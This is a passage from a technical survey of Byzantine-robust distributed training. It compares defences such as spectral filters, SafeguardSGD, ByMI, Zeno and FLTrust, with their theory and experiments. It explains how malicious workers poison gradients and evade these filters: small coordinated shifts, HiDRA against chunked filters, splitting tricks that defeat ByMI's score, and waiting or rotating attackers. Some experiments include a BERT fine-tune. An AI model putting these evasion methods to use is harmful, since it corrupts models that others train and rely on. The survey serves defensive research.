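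| Length of the shift | Variance it adds | Displacement of the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 160,000 | 200 |
| 700 | 78,400 | 140 |
| 350 | 19,600 | 70 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 20 |

At a length of about 350, the shift adds no more variance than noise does. If the shift is shorter, the leading direction points toward honest messages, and a filter that kept removing messages would discard those. A stopping rule with Data and Diggavi's factor of four would already stop the filter at a shift of about 700, even if the server knew the noise level exactly. The attacker could then displace the average by 140 without losing a message. That is about the length of the true gradient when the batch size equals the noise scale.

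When d is much larger than n, the spectral filter can miss shifts of up to about σ√(d/(nε(1 − ε))), because noise hides them. A distance filter misses shifts of up to about σ√d, so the spectral filter's limit is lower by a factor of √(nε(1 − ε)), which is only 2.8 here. Adding workers would reduce the limit from 350 to 38 with 5,000 workers, and to 5 with a million. Alternatively, a batch 100 times as large would reduce σ to 0.1 and the limit from 350 to 35.

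With 40 honest messages, a spectral filter can lower the worst-case error bound by a factor of at most √39, or about 6. This is because a covariance matrix computed from 40 messages has at most 39 nonzero eigenvalues, so the largest is at least 1/39 of the total variance. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) calls the median and the trimmed mean "weak" because their worst-case error grows with √d, and spectral filters "strong" because theirs is a multiple of the honest messages' largest standard deviation in any direction. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) puts the possible gain at √d if the honest covariance is nearly equal in all directions. A gain that large, which would be 1,000 here, requires more workers than parameters.

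### Computing the leading direction

For a million parameters, the covariance matrix has 10¹² entries and would fill about four terabytes. Yi and colleagues state that eigenvector-based filters take time at least proportional to nd², compared with n²d for their own clustering method.

That estimate is too pessimistic when there are fewer workers than parameters. Data and Diggavi point out that the server can find the leading direction from the d × n table of residuals without building the d × d matrix. Each pass then takes time proportional to n²d, and there are at most about n passes. The simpler version of the filter needs even less computation. The server can compute every score from the n × n table of inner products between the messages, so it goes through the long vectors only once. For 50 workers and a million parameters, this takes about 2.5 billion multiplications, similar to computing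 Krum's pairwise distances.

Another shortcut, used in a variant of Data and Diggavi's algorithm, is for each worker to send only k random coordinates of its gradient, where k is at least the number of honest workers. This reduces communication and the filter's work by a factor of d/k. Data and Diggavi prove that the convergence rate and the final error stay of the same order. They reject coarsely rounding each coordinate instead, because larger batches would not reduce the rounding error.

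*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) proposes a divide-and-conquer filter. The server samples coordinates, scores the messages along the leading direction of the sample, and discards those with the highest scores. It repeats this with new samples and averages only the messages that survive every time. Sampling works because it shrinks the shift and the noise by about the same factor. With 10,000 of the million coordinates, an evenly spread shift of length 1,000 adds 1,600 to the variance, and the largest noise eigenvalue is about 230. The ratio is about 7, compared with 8 for the full vectors. A single sample would probably miss a shift confined to a few coordinates.

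Lee and colleagues use random projection to compress each message into a much shorter vector, called a sketch. For a million parameters, a sketch of about 1,400 numbers is enough to keep distances within 10% of their original values. Their filter, RandEigen, estimates the leading eigenvector of the sketches' covariance matrix by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix until it points close to that eigenvector. The filter then removes messages at random, with a probability proportional to their distance from the mean along this direction. It stops when the largest eigenvalue settles, so it needs no threshold. Running time grows almost in proportion to nd. But with fewer than about 1,400 workers, the table of inner products takes less arithmetic than the sketch.

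### Experiments

Earlier practical versions of spectral filters saved time by dividing the gradient into chunks of 1,000 coordinates and filtering each chunk separately. Chunking loses the guarantee, because an attacker can stay just below the threshold in every chunk and the small errors add up. The HiDRA attack does this. Lee and colleagues tested it on MNIST with 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the time per round under HiDRA.

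| Rule | No attack | Attack designed for the trimmed mean | HiDRA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.5 | 14.7 | 10.0 | under 0.01 |
| Filtering in chunks | 93.0 | 94.1 | 9.8 | 37.5 |
| No-Regret in chunks | 93.5 | 93.8 | 10.0 | 36.4 |
| RandEigen | 94.5 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 2.1 |

RandEigen also kept 92.7% accuracy under HiDRA when 20 workers fine-tuned BERT, a language model with roughly 130 million parameters, while the chunked filters fell below 50%. But HiDRA targets chunks and fixed thresholds, which RandEigen doesn't use, so the result does not show how well RandEigen would withstand an attack designed for it. The theory covers only ε below 1/12, and the tested value was 0.2. At that value, the safeguard that stops the filter once fewer than (1 − 5ε)n messages remain has no effect, because that number is zero.

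Lee and colleagues did not include distance filters. Allouah and colleagues compared CAF with Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and several kinds of median, using a network with 431,080 parameters. On MNIST, with five Byzantine workers among 15, CAF reached about 90% accuracy when the attackers used false labels, almost the same as without an attack. The trimmed mean and the medians reached little more than 50% at best. Multi-Krum matched CAF against false labels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but did much worse against reversed gradients and on MNIST.

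CAF also withstood the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*. With five of 100 workers Byzantine, it reached 83% on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, matching an unattacked baseline. All these experiments added random noise during training to protect privacy, which also affects how easily a filter can find false messages. CAF's advantage may therefore be larger or smaller in training without the noise.

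Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on dimension in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. Their server also has a small root dataset. After spectral filtering, it uses this trusted data to estimate the gradient's components in the few most variable directions and takes the rest from the workers' average, so it can tolerate a Byzantine majority. They compared it with Zeno and with a filter that measures distance from the server's own gradient, both of which used the same 50 trusted examples.

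In a linear regression with 500 workers, 400 of them Byzantine, all three methods performed about equally with 20 parameters. The spectral method did better with 50 parameters, and its lead was larger with 100. These models have far fewer parameters than workers, so the noise eigenvalue is small. Liu and colleagues' error bound also requires the number of workers to grow with d. On MNIST, with about 25,000 parameters, the spectral method did better when 80% of the workers were Byzantine, but its lead was slight when 20% were. Both tests used random noise and reversed gradients as attacks, and neither included a small coordinated shift.

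## Watching each worker over many rounds

In the example with 50 workers, a million parameters and σ = 1, a shift of length 100 passes both distance and spectral filters. One shift this small does little harm to a model that trains for thousands of rounds, so a Byzantine worker has to repeat it. A server that keeps a record of each worker can add up the repeated shifts.

### Why small shifts add up

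The server can sum each worker's messages over T rounds. All workers receive the same parameters in each round, so the true gradients contribute the same total to every sum, even as the model changes. If a worker adds the same shift s every round, its sum moves by a distance of T|s|. The noise in an honest worker's messages changes direction each round and partly cancels, so its total length is only about σ√(dT).

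| Rounds | Summed shift | Summed honest noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 2,500 | 250,000 | 50,000 |

The summed shift exceeds the summed noise after dσ²/|s|² rounds, which is 100 here. Summing over T rounds makes a shift as visible as a batch T times as large would, without extra gradient computation. But it delays detection, and until the server acts, ten Byzantine workers move the average by 20 in every round.

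The argument relies heavily on the i.i.d. assumption. If an honest worker's data shift its gradient by a constant vector of length 100, that worker's sum drifts away just as a Byzantine worker's does.

### Sums, thresholds and permanent removal

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, built a filter on this argument, called ByzantineSGD. In each round, the server checks three quantities for every worker:

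- the sum of its gradients so far,
- the sum of the inner products between each gradient and the model's displacement from its starting point at that time, and
- its current gradient.

For the two vectors, the server compares each worker with a reference worker, which can be any worker whose vector is close to those of more than half the others. For the inner products, which are single numbers, it compares each worker with the median. The server permanently removes any worker that is too far from the reference on any of the three.

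The second sum catches errors that cancel over time but still do harm. A Byzantine worker could push the model further in the direction it had already moved, then reverse the push whenever the model crossed back. Its errors would add up to almost zero, but their inner products with the displacement would all have the same sign.

The thresholds for both sums grow with √T, as does the noise from honest workers. Alistarh and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the server never removes an honest worker. Some Byzantine workers may stay, but only if their errors are too small to affect the guarantee. The proof covers convex (bowl-shaped) losses and any Byzantine fraction below one half.

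Ignoring constants, logarithms and a smaller term, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + ε². With 50 workers, this is 0.02 if all are honest (ε = 0) and 0.06 if ten are Byzantine (ε = 0.2), so training takes about three times as many rounds. That is still far fewer than a single honest machine would need, since its value is 1.

No algorithm can avoid the ε² term. If two training problems differ slightly in every round, the difference in a worker's whole record grows only with √T relative to the noise. While this relative difference is smaller than about ε, the Byzantine workers can choose their messages so that the server cannot tell the two problems apart.

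The paper has no experiments, and its thresholds are very conservative. In the running example, with a 1% chance of failure, the threshold exceeds the summed shift of length 100 unless training lasts about 35,000 rounds. A practical filter needs a tighter threshold than the theorem gives.

### SafeguardSGD

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Its algorithm, SafeguardSGD, keeps two sums of each worker's gradients, one over a short window of rounds and one over a longer window. Each sum restarts from zero when its window ends. The server removes a worker if either sum is too far from that of a reference worker, and averages the remaining workers' gradients.

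They prove that the model spends a constant fraction of its rounds near a local minimum, where the gradient is almost zero and the loss does not curve sharply downwards in any direction. The number of rounds is again proportional to 1/n + ε². It also grows with d, unless the aim is only to reach a point where the gradient is small. The proof adds random noise to each step to move the model off saddle points, but the experiments omit it because ordinary sampling noise is enough.

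In the experiments, the server also sets the threshold from the data. For each worker, it finds the distance within which just over half of the workers lie, and the worker with the smallest such distance becomes the reference. The server then removes any worker whose distance from the reference is more than 1.5 times that smallest distance. The threshold has a fixed minimum so that the server doesn't remove workers while all the sums are still small.

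Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. The windows were 500 rounds (one epoch, or pass through the training data) and 3,000 rounds (six epochs). The table gives the best test accuracy, in per cent, from three runs with different step sizes. Training on the honest workers alone gave 91.7%. The older methods are Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Zeno.

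| Attack | Byzantine workers removed | SafeguardSGD | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift, 0.3 standard deviations | all four | 91.8 | 33.4 |
| Reversed gradients | all four | 92.1 | 59.7 |
| False labels | none | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | none | 91.4 | 77.3 |
| Reversed gradients × 0.6 | none | 89.3 | 74.5 |
| Reversed gradients × 0.7 | one, two and four in the three runs | 92.1 | 33.4 |

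Krum's proof doesn't cover four Byzantine workers, but even with three, Krum reached only 22.4% under the small shift. Plain averaging reached 81.4% against reversed gradients, higher than any of the older defences.

Within 150 rounds, SafeguardSGD removed every worker that sent the small shift. The accumulation argument implies that, after 100 rounds of a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, a Byzantine worker's sum should be about 2.2 times as far from an honest worker's sum as two honest workers' sums are from each other. The measured distances were at least 12.5 between honest and Byzantine workers and 5.3 to 6.3 between honest workers, which fits the prediction well.

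The attack scaled by 0.6 was designed to stay below the threshold. It lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by eight, from 68% to 60%, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Unlike a constant shift, a reversed gradient changes direction as the true gradient does, so its errors probably partly cancel over a window, even though each one opposes the current step.

### Momentum as a record

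The workers can also keep the record themselves. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), each honest worker sends its momentum, a running average of its own gradients, and the server combines these with a robust rule. Each round, the worker multiplies the old average by β and adds 1 − β times the new gradient. With β = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last 100 rounds and reduces the noise in the running example from a length of 1,000 to about 71. A steady shift of length 100 stays the same size, so it is now larger than the noise. The server needs no threshold for removal, but the average includes gradients computed for older versions of the model.

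Other defences use related records. Sentinel keeps running averages for models split across machines, and Gauntlet keeps a rating for each participant.

### Controlling false discoveries

When removal is permanent, a false positive means the server loses an honest worker's data for the rest of training. *ByMI* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of honest workers among those flagged. The operator chooses a target, such as 10%, and does not need to know how many workers are Byzantine.

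ByMI (Byzantine Machine Identification) works as follows.

1. **Splitting.** Each worker divides its examples at random into two halves and sends a gradient for each half.
2. **Centre.** The server estimates the honest mean from the first gradients only, using a robust method such as a spectral filter.
3. **Score.** The server subtracts this centre from both of a worker's gradients and takes the inner product of the results. It may first rescale the coordinates or project the gradients onto the leading eigenvector.
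4. **Threshold.** The server chooses the lowest threshold ℓ at which one plus the number of scores below −ℓ, divided by the number above ℓ, is no more than the target. It flags the workers above ℓ.

For an honest worker, the noise in the two halves is independent, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. A worker with false data has the same displacement in both halves, which makes its score positive. The number of large negative scores is therefore a rough estimate of how many honest workers have large positive scores by chance. The server adds one to this number and divides by the number of large positive scores to estimate the share of those workers that are honest. If 12 workers score above ℓ and none below −ℓ, the estimated share is 1/12, or about 8%. If one scores below −ℓ, the estimate rises to 17% and the server has to raise the threshold.

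Because of the added one, ByMI cannot flag fewer than ten workers at a target of 10%, so it is of little use for finding a single faulty machine among 50.

In the running example, an honest score varies around zero by about 2,000, while a shift of length 100 in both halves adds up to 10,000. ByMI could therefore detect in one round a shift that distance and spectral filters miss. However, the theorem applies only when the shift is at least comparable in length to the honest noise, the honest data are i.i.d., the estimate of the centre is accurate and there are many identifiable Byzantine workers.

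Qian and colleagues tested detection in the first round of training, so these results involve no accumulated history. The model was a 200-parameter classifier on features from a pretrained network. On CIFAR-10 there were 124 workers, a tenth of them Byzantine, and the target was 10%. The percentages in the table are averages over 500 repetitions, and ByMI was run with a spectral filter and rescaled coordinates.

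| Method | Corrupted inputs: false discoveries | Corrupted inputs: Byzantine workers found | Reversed gradients × 0.2: false discoveries | Reversed gradients × 0.2: Byzantine workers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByMI | 5.5 | 81.7 | 5.4 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 52.5 | 59.4 | 78.9 | 26.4 |
| FABA | 50.6 | 61.8 | 96.1 | 4.9 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Krum and FABA because they had to flag 20% more workers than were Byzantine. Even with a perfect ranking, about one in six flagged workers would have been a false discovery, but that does not explain most of the gap. Against reversed gradients, FABA found fewer Byzantine workers than random selection would have, probably because the false messages contained no noise and so lay close to the mean.

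An attacker who knows the test can defeat it. A Byzantine worker can add s + u to one gradient and s − u to the other, which gives a score of |s|² − |u|². If u is longer than s, the score is negative, although the average of the two gradients still contains the whole shift s. The negative score also raises the threshold for the other workers. ByMI's theory avoids this problem by assuming that Byzantine machines hold false data but follow the procedure. Qian and colleagues leave other kinds of attack to future work.

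*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adapts ByMI to networks without a server. The machines first train with an existing robust method. Each then tests its neighbours once, permanently ignores those it flags, and continues with ordinary averaging. Robust rules leave a small bias in every update, and removing the Byzantine machines eliminates it. On MNIST, with 150 machines and a fifth of them Byzantine, the gradient's length fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 after 500 rounds. With the robust methods alone, it stayed between 1 and 10, or grew.

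Detection was almost perfect in the main experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and final accuracy on MNIST was about 97%. However, the measured share of false discoveries exceeded the 20% target in five of 18 settings and reached 39.9% in one. In simulations, the test missed more Byzantine machines when their data were only slightly false, and became less reliable once 30% of the machines were Byzantine.

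### Attackers that wait or move

A machine can easily evade a one-time test by behaving honestly until the test is over. In Zhang and colleagues' method, neighbours never retest a machine, so it can send anything after they have tested it.

Sums over the whole of training have a similar weakness, because they can miss a short burst of false gradients from a worker that is otherwise honest. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attacked ByzantineSGD with four workers that multiplied their gradients by −5 for five consecutive epochs and were otherwise honest. The workers' total deviations stayed within the range of an honest worker's, so the server did not remove them. When the attack began in the first 75 epochs, the model's parameters diverged within one epoch. When it began after epoch 120, accuracy fell to 11% within two epochs and never recovered above 40%. These results are for a neural network, which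 the algorithm's proof does not cover.

Windows limit this, because earlier good behaviour stops counting when the sum restarts. SafeguardSGD quickly caught a worker that was honest for half an epoch and then began to send the small shift. But a short window leaves less time for a steady shift to build up. If the threshold is twice the typical honest noise, the running example allows a steady shift of up to 200 with a window of 100 rounds, but only 20 with a window of 10,000. Using both a short and a long window gives some protection against both kinds of attack.

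The server can also readmit every worker when the longer window ends. This brings back machines that had only a temporary fault, and it still works when honest and Byzantine workers swap identities every six epochs. With these resets, SafeguardSGD stayed accurate under the small shift. But after each reset, Byzantine workers can send false gradients until the server catches them again.

Faster changes make the record useless. Suppose an attacker controls ten of the 50 workers in every round and rotates them so that each is Byzantine one round in five. After 1,000 rounds, every worker's sum includes 200 shifts of length 100, or 20,000 in total. The sums then differ only by noise, even though the attacker has moved the average by 20 in every round. Chen, Su and Xu's definition of a Byzantine attacker allows this rotation, and rules that look at one round at a time, such as Krum, can in theory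 tolerate it. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead use the standard fault model of distributed computing, in which the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. They point out that single-round rules fail against the small shift anyway, so fixed identities may be a necessary assumption.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) offers a compromise called DynaBRO, which uses evidence from a single round. Each worker computes a random number of gradients in the round, usually two or four but occasionally many more, and the server applies a robust rule to the workers' averages. The set of Byzantine workers can therefore change between rounds without harm. Training converges as fast as it would with a fixed set, provided that the set changes during a round in no more than about √T of the T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The extra gradients require computation that summing over rounds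 would avoid.

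## Zeno: testing each gradient on the server's own sample

When the Byzantine workers change from round to round, records of past messages no longer help identify them. Filters that compare the messages within one round need an honest majority. A server that has its own hold-out data can avoid both limits by testing each message on that data. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses this test as a filter that needs, in principle, only one honest worker.

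### The score

In each round, the server draws a few examples at random and calculates f_r, the average loss on them. It then gives every message u the score

f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where x stands for the current parameters, γ for the step size and ρ for a small constant. The first two terms measure how far the loss on the sample falls if the server takes a step with u alone. The third penalises long messages. The server discards the b messages with the lowest scores and averages the other n − b.

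For a model with one parameter x and a loss of x²/2 on every example, the true gradient at x = 1 is 1. With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, the values in most of Xie and colleagues' experiments, three possible messages receive the following scores.

| Message u | New x | Fall in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.0005 | 0.0945 |
| −1 | 1.1 | −0.105 | 0.0005 | −0.1055 |
| 50 | −4 | −7.5 | 1.25 | −8.75 |

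The message 50 points the right way but overshoots the minimum so far that the loss rises. The score measures progress regardless of whether the worker is honest. A Byzantine worker that sent 9 would score about 0.45, well above the honest message, because a step with 9 takes the model almost to the minimum. Zeno would keep the Byzantine message, which would do no harm.

The penalty is needed because the server averages the messages it keeps. Two steps can each lower the loss while their average raises it, if they lead into separate valleys with a ridge between them. This can happen only where the loss curves downwards, and the proof requires ρ to be large enough to offset that curvature. With ρ = 0.0005 and γ = 0.1, the guarantee holds only if the downward curvature is at most 0.1 in every direction. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks need a larger ρ in theory, but a larger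 ρ would make the score less sensitive to the loss. They therefore keep it small and assume that the loss is convex near the current parameters.

### Why one honest worker can be enough

Suppose that three workers are honest and the server keeps no more than three messages. The highest-scoring message kept then scores at least as high on the sample as the best honest message, and the same holds for the second and third. With a single honest worker, the server sets b = n − 1 and keeps only the highest-scoring message. A false message can be the one kept only if it scores at least as high as the honest one.

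The argument fails if b is smaller than the number of Byzantine workers. With 20 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, and b = 10, the server keeps 10 messages, but only 8 workers are honest. At least 2 false messages therefore enter the average, because Zeno has no minimum score that would exclude them. The operator still needs an upper bound on the number of Byzantine workers, though this bound can exceed half of the workers.

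Setting b too high is safer but discards honest messages. The noise term in Xie and colleagues' theorem is proportional to (b − εn + 1)(1 − ε)n/(n − b)². With 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, this factor rises from 0.08 at b = 8 to 0.94 at b = 12.

Zeno's performance depended heavily on b in experiments in *Bant* (2025), a paper on a related defence. Five hospitals trained a model to detect atrial fibrillation in electrocardiograms, and three of them sent random gradients. The measure was the square root of sensitivity times specificity, which is 1 for a perfect detector. With Zeno it was 0.16 for b = 2, 0.95 for b = 3 and 0.82 for b = 4.

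The server draws its sample only after all the messages have arrived, because a Byzantine worker that knew the examples in advance could compute a message that lowers the loss on them and raises it everywhere else. Xie and colleagues allow the attacker to know the distribution of the data, but not which examples the server will draw. Their attacker is weaker than the one Chen, Su and Xu define, which knows even the server's random choices.

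Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, give a simple argument that the server must keep some information secret when half the workers may be Byzantine. If the attacker knows the mean of the server's trusted gradients, it can replace half of the honest messages with their mirror images across that mean. The server then receives two equally large clusters at the same distance from its own estimate and cannot tell which is honest, so the workers' messages add no information beyond the trusted data.

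### Tests on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, eight or twelve of them faulty. Each worker used 100 examples per round, and the server used only four to score the workers' messages. They compared Zeno with plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median and Krum, and averaged each result over ten runs.

In one set of tests, the faulty workers trained on flipped labels, as in Yin and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. Zeno did about as well as Krum when eight workers were faulty, and much better than all three other rules when twelve were.

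In another set of experiments, the faulty workers all sent the same gradient with its sign reversed. Plain averaging did well with eight faulty workers, which surprised Xie and colleagues. It did well because the twelve honest gradients outweigh the eight reversed ones, leaving (12 − 8)/20, or a fifth, of the true gradient. Training is slower but still moves in the right direction. With twelve faulty workers, the average is minus a fifth of the true gradient, and Zeno was the only rule that avoided divergence.

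Krum and the median need an honest majority, so they unsurprisingly failed with twelve faulty workers. It is more informative that Zeno coped with a faulty majority by testing gradients on four examples. Even a single example worked against eight workers with flipped labels, and larger samples improved convergence only slightly. But flipped labels and reversed signs both raise the loss strongly, so they are easy to detect by testing the loss. Xie and colleagues did not test Zeno against the small coordinated shift.

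In another experiment, each worker had a separate part of the dataset, so honest gradients differed systematically. With flipped labels, Zeno still made reasonable progress, while the other rules did much worse, Krum most of all. However, the server still drew its examples from the whole dataset. This is realistic for volunteer computing, where an organiser owns the data and hands out parts of it, but not for federated learning, where the server doesn't have access to the whole dataset.

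The test adds work for the server. Scoring 20 messages on four examples takes 84 evaluations of the loss, counting those for the current model. Xie and colleagues treat each evaluation as roughly equal to one of Krum's 190 distance calculations, and by that measure Zeno needs less computation than Krum. This understates Zeno's computation, since a convolutional network uses each parameter many times per image. *Bant* reports that with a larger network, ten workers and a sample of 500 images, a round took 38 seconds with Zeno and 18 with plain averaging.

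### A gap in the proof

Xie and colleagues prove that training with Zeno converges as fast as training without faults, down to a level of error set by the noise in the workers' gradients. The bound contains no term for the noise in f_r, so they conclude that the server could, in theory, score messages on a single example.

This cannot hold in general. If the sample were so noisy that the ranking was nearly random, the server would keep false messages about as often as honest ones, and a Byzantine majority would control the average.

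The proof goes wrong in the step from the sample to the true loss. For parameters chosen without reference to the sample, f_r equals the true loss on average. The proof applies this to the parameters the server reaches after averaging the highest-scoring messages, but the server chose those messages because they did well on this sample. *Bant*, by Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (final version 2026), identified the error.

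Suppose all 20 messages leave the true loss unchanged, so their scores differ only by chance. The eight highest-scoring messages will still appear to lower the loss, by about 0.9 standard deviations of the score on average, and the proof counts this apparent fall as real progress.

Molodtsov and colleagues keep one fixed sample of N examples throughout training and add an error term for the difference between the sample's gradient and the true gradient. This term shrinks roughly as 1/N. The bound for Zeno++, Xie and colleagues' follow-up to Zeno, also includes the variance of the hold-out gradient. Zhao and Wan use that bound to calculate a final error of order √(d/N) for both Zeno and Zeno++, which is no better in order of magnitude than training on the trusted examples alone.

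The guarantee for disjoint data has a different weakness. Its error term is more than 4b/n times the largest expected squared length of an honest gradient. Once b reaches a quarter of the n workers, the theorem's upper bound on the length of the true gradient is one that the gradient could never exceed anyway. Both test settings, with eight and twelve faulty workers out of 20, fall in that range, so the evidence for Zeno on disjoint data is purely experimental.

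### How precise the sample has to be

A first-order calculation gives a better idea of when the test works. Let g be the true gradient and g + e the gradient on the server's sample, where the error e has standard deviation σ_r in each coordinate. For a small step size γ, applying a message u lowers the loss on that sample by about γ⟨g + e, u⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product.

An honest worker sends g + z, where z is noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate. A Byzantine worker sends g + s, where the shift s has length σ√d and points directly against g. This is the shift that defeats distance filters. The honest message's score exceeds the false one's by about

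γ⟨g + e, z − s⟩.

The signal in this difference is −γ⟨g, s⟩ = γσ√d‖g‖. The noise comes mainly from the products of e with z and of e with s, each of which has a standard deviation of γσσ_r√d. Dividing the signal by one of these gives

‖g‖/σ_r,

the length of the true gradient divided by the hold-out gradient's noise per coordinate. Counting both sources of noise lowers the ratio by a factor of √2, and the length penalty changes the signal by only 1% at Zeno's settings. The number of parameters has cancelled out. Krum's proof, by comparison, requires a gradient several times longer than σ√d.

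Suppose each worker in the running example (50 workers, a million parameters, σ = 1) uses 100 examples and the server uses four. The server's noise is then √(100/4) = 5 per coordinate. The table shows the chance that a false message outscores a given honest one, assuming the noise is Gaussian and independent across coordinates.

| Length of true gradient | Ratio, 4 examples | Chance, 4 examples | Ratio, 100 examples | Chance, 100 examples |
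|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | 28 | almost 0 | 141 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.2% | 20 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 8% | 10 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 24% | 5 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 44% | 1 | 24% |

A gradient of length 141 corresponds to a combined batch equal to the noise scale. At that length, four examples are more than enough for Zeno to detect a shift that makes Krum choose a false message. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 tests, where one example was enough.

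As training nears its goal, however, the gradient shrinks, while the sample's noise may not. Each time the gradient halves, the server needs four times as many examples to keep the same ratio of gradient to noise. Failures also do more damage at this stage. If ten of the 40 messages that the server averages are false, they displace the result by 250, which is 25 times the length of a true gradient of length 10.

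The server also tends to miss false messages together, because identical messages have identical scores and one unlucky sample can lead it to accept them all. If b equals the number of Byzantine workers, a false message only has to outscore the worst honest one to be accepted. With 40 honest workers, the ratio has to be nearly 5 before the server reliably discards all ten false messages.

One of the electrocardiogram tests may show this effect. When two of the five hospitals sent the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*, the detector scored only 0.01 with b = 2 but 0.95 with b = 3. *Bant* attributes the failure to a poor choice of b, but b = 2 met Zeno's condition because it was not below the number of attackers, so a noisy ranking is a more likely cause.

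A shorter shift is harder to detect because the noise in the honest scores stays the same. For a shift of length 100 and a gradient of length 141, the ratio with four examples is 2.8. Detection at this ratio is imperfect, but distance and spectral filters cannot detect this shift at all in a single round.

The direction of the shift matters more than its length. A shift at right angles to the true gradient leaves the loss unchanged to first order, so the test can't detect it. The test also misses a backdoor, because the server's sample contains no inputs with the trigger pattern. Real gradient noise is also stronger in some directions than in others. If it is strong along the true gradient, the server needs a larger sample than the table shows.

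### Distance and angle from a trusted gradient

Zeno evaluates the loss separately for every message. A server can save work by instead computing one gradient on its trusted data and comparing every message with it.

Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2019), compare messages with the server's own gradient by distance. As Zhao and Wan describe the method, the server discards every message that lies too far from that gradient. Any number of workers may be Byzantine, because the reference is the server's trusted gradient rather than an honest majority. But the server still cannot detect the small coordinated shift by distance. In the running example, honest messages and false ones with a shift of length 1,000 lie equally far from the server's gradient on average. An inner product with the same gradient separates them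 by 28 standard deviations.

*Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses that inner product. The method is designed for asynchronous training, in which the server updates the model as soon as any message arrives and so has no others to rank it against. The server rescales the message u to the length of its own gradient v, calculates γ⟨v, u⟩ − ρ‖u‖², and accepts the message if the result is above a fixed threshold slightly below zero. It recomputes v in the background, only every ten steps or so.

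Because u and v have the same length, this tests the angle between them. With the paper's settings, the cosine similarity must be at least 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². It must therefore be positive when v is longer than about 2.2, but when v is shorter than about 0.31, the server accepts every message, even an exactly reversed gradient. Rescaling limits the damage because an accepted message is never longer than v.

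Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four or eight of which sent their gradient multiplied by −10. The server held 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. With four faulty workers, training converged slightly more slowly than it did without an attack, and it still made reasonable progress with eight. Zeno++ also did much better than training on the server's images alone, so the workers' gradients helped.

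The drawback was a high rate of false positives, with Zeno++ discarding about half of the honest gradients. Kardam, the only earlier defence for asynchronous training, discarded nearly 99% of them under the same attack. One possible reason, based on the running example, is that two honest gradients have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 when noise makes up most of a gradient's length. Even a threshold of 0.02 therefore falls in the middle of the honest gradients.

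*FLTrust* (2020) weights each worker's update by its angle to the server's own update, which the server computes by training on a small root dataset. Each worker gets a trust score based on the cosine similarity between the two updates. The server then rescales all the workers' updates to the same length and takes their average, weighted by trust score. In tests on six datasets, FLTrust matched the accuracy that plain averaging reaches when there is no attack, even when many workers were malicious and had adapted their attack to the defence.

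Later comparisons are much less favourable. *Bant* reports that FLTrust reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, but 10%, no better than guessing, when five of the ten workers sent random gradients. This is strange because a random vector with millions of coordinates has a cosine similarity of less than 0.001 with almost any reference, so FLTrust should give it almost no weight. The paper attributes the failure to relying on an honest majority, but FLTrust compares each message only with the server's update.

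### Weights from the loss

Bant, a method by Molodtsov and colleagues, returns to measuring the loss itself but does not require choosing b. It weights each worker in proportion to how much its message lowers the loss on a fixed trial sample, and averages this weight with the worker's earlier ones. A message that fails to lower the loss gets no weight in that round. The earlier weights protect an honest worker whose gradient happens to raise the loss once, but they also let a Byzantine worker build up weight before it attacks.

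With a trial sample of 500 images and ten workers, Bant reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when half the workers sent random gradients, and 86% when four sent the small shift. Zeno fell to 10% in both tests, but its b was set to 3, which was below the number of attackers. Without an attack, Bant reached 86% and plain averaging reached 90%. Bant remained stable with a trial sample of only 100 images.

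A variant, AutoBant, searches for the weights that minimise the trial loss. This gives it a better convergence guarantee, but it failed with a sample of 100 images. Even with the larger sample, accuracy under the small shift fell from 83% to 72% when the search ran for 75 steps instead of 60. The paper attributes this drop to overfitting to a single worker. The cause resembles the flaw in Zeno's proof, since the more closely the server fits its choice to the sample, the less the loss on that sample indicates about the true loss.

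### Who holds the data

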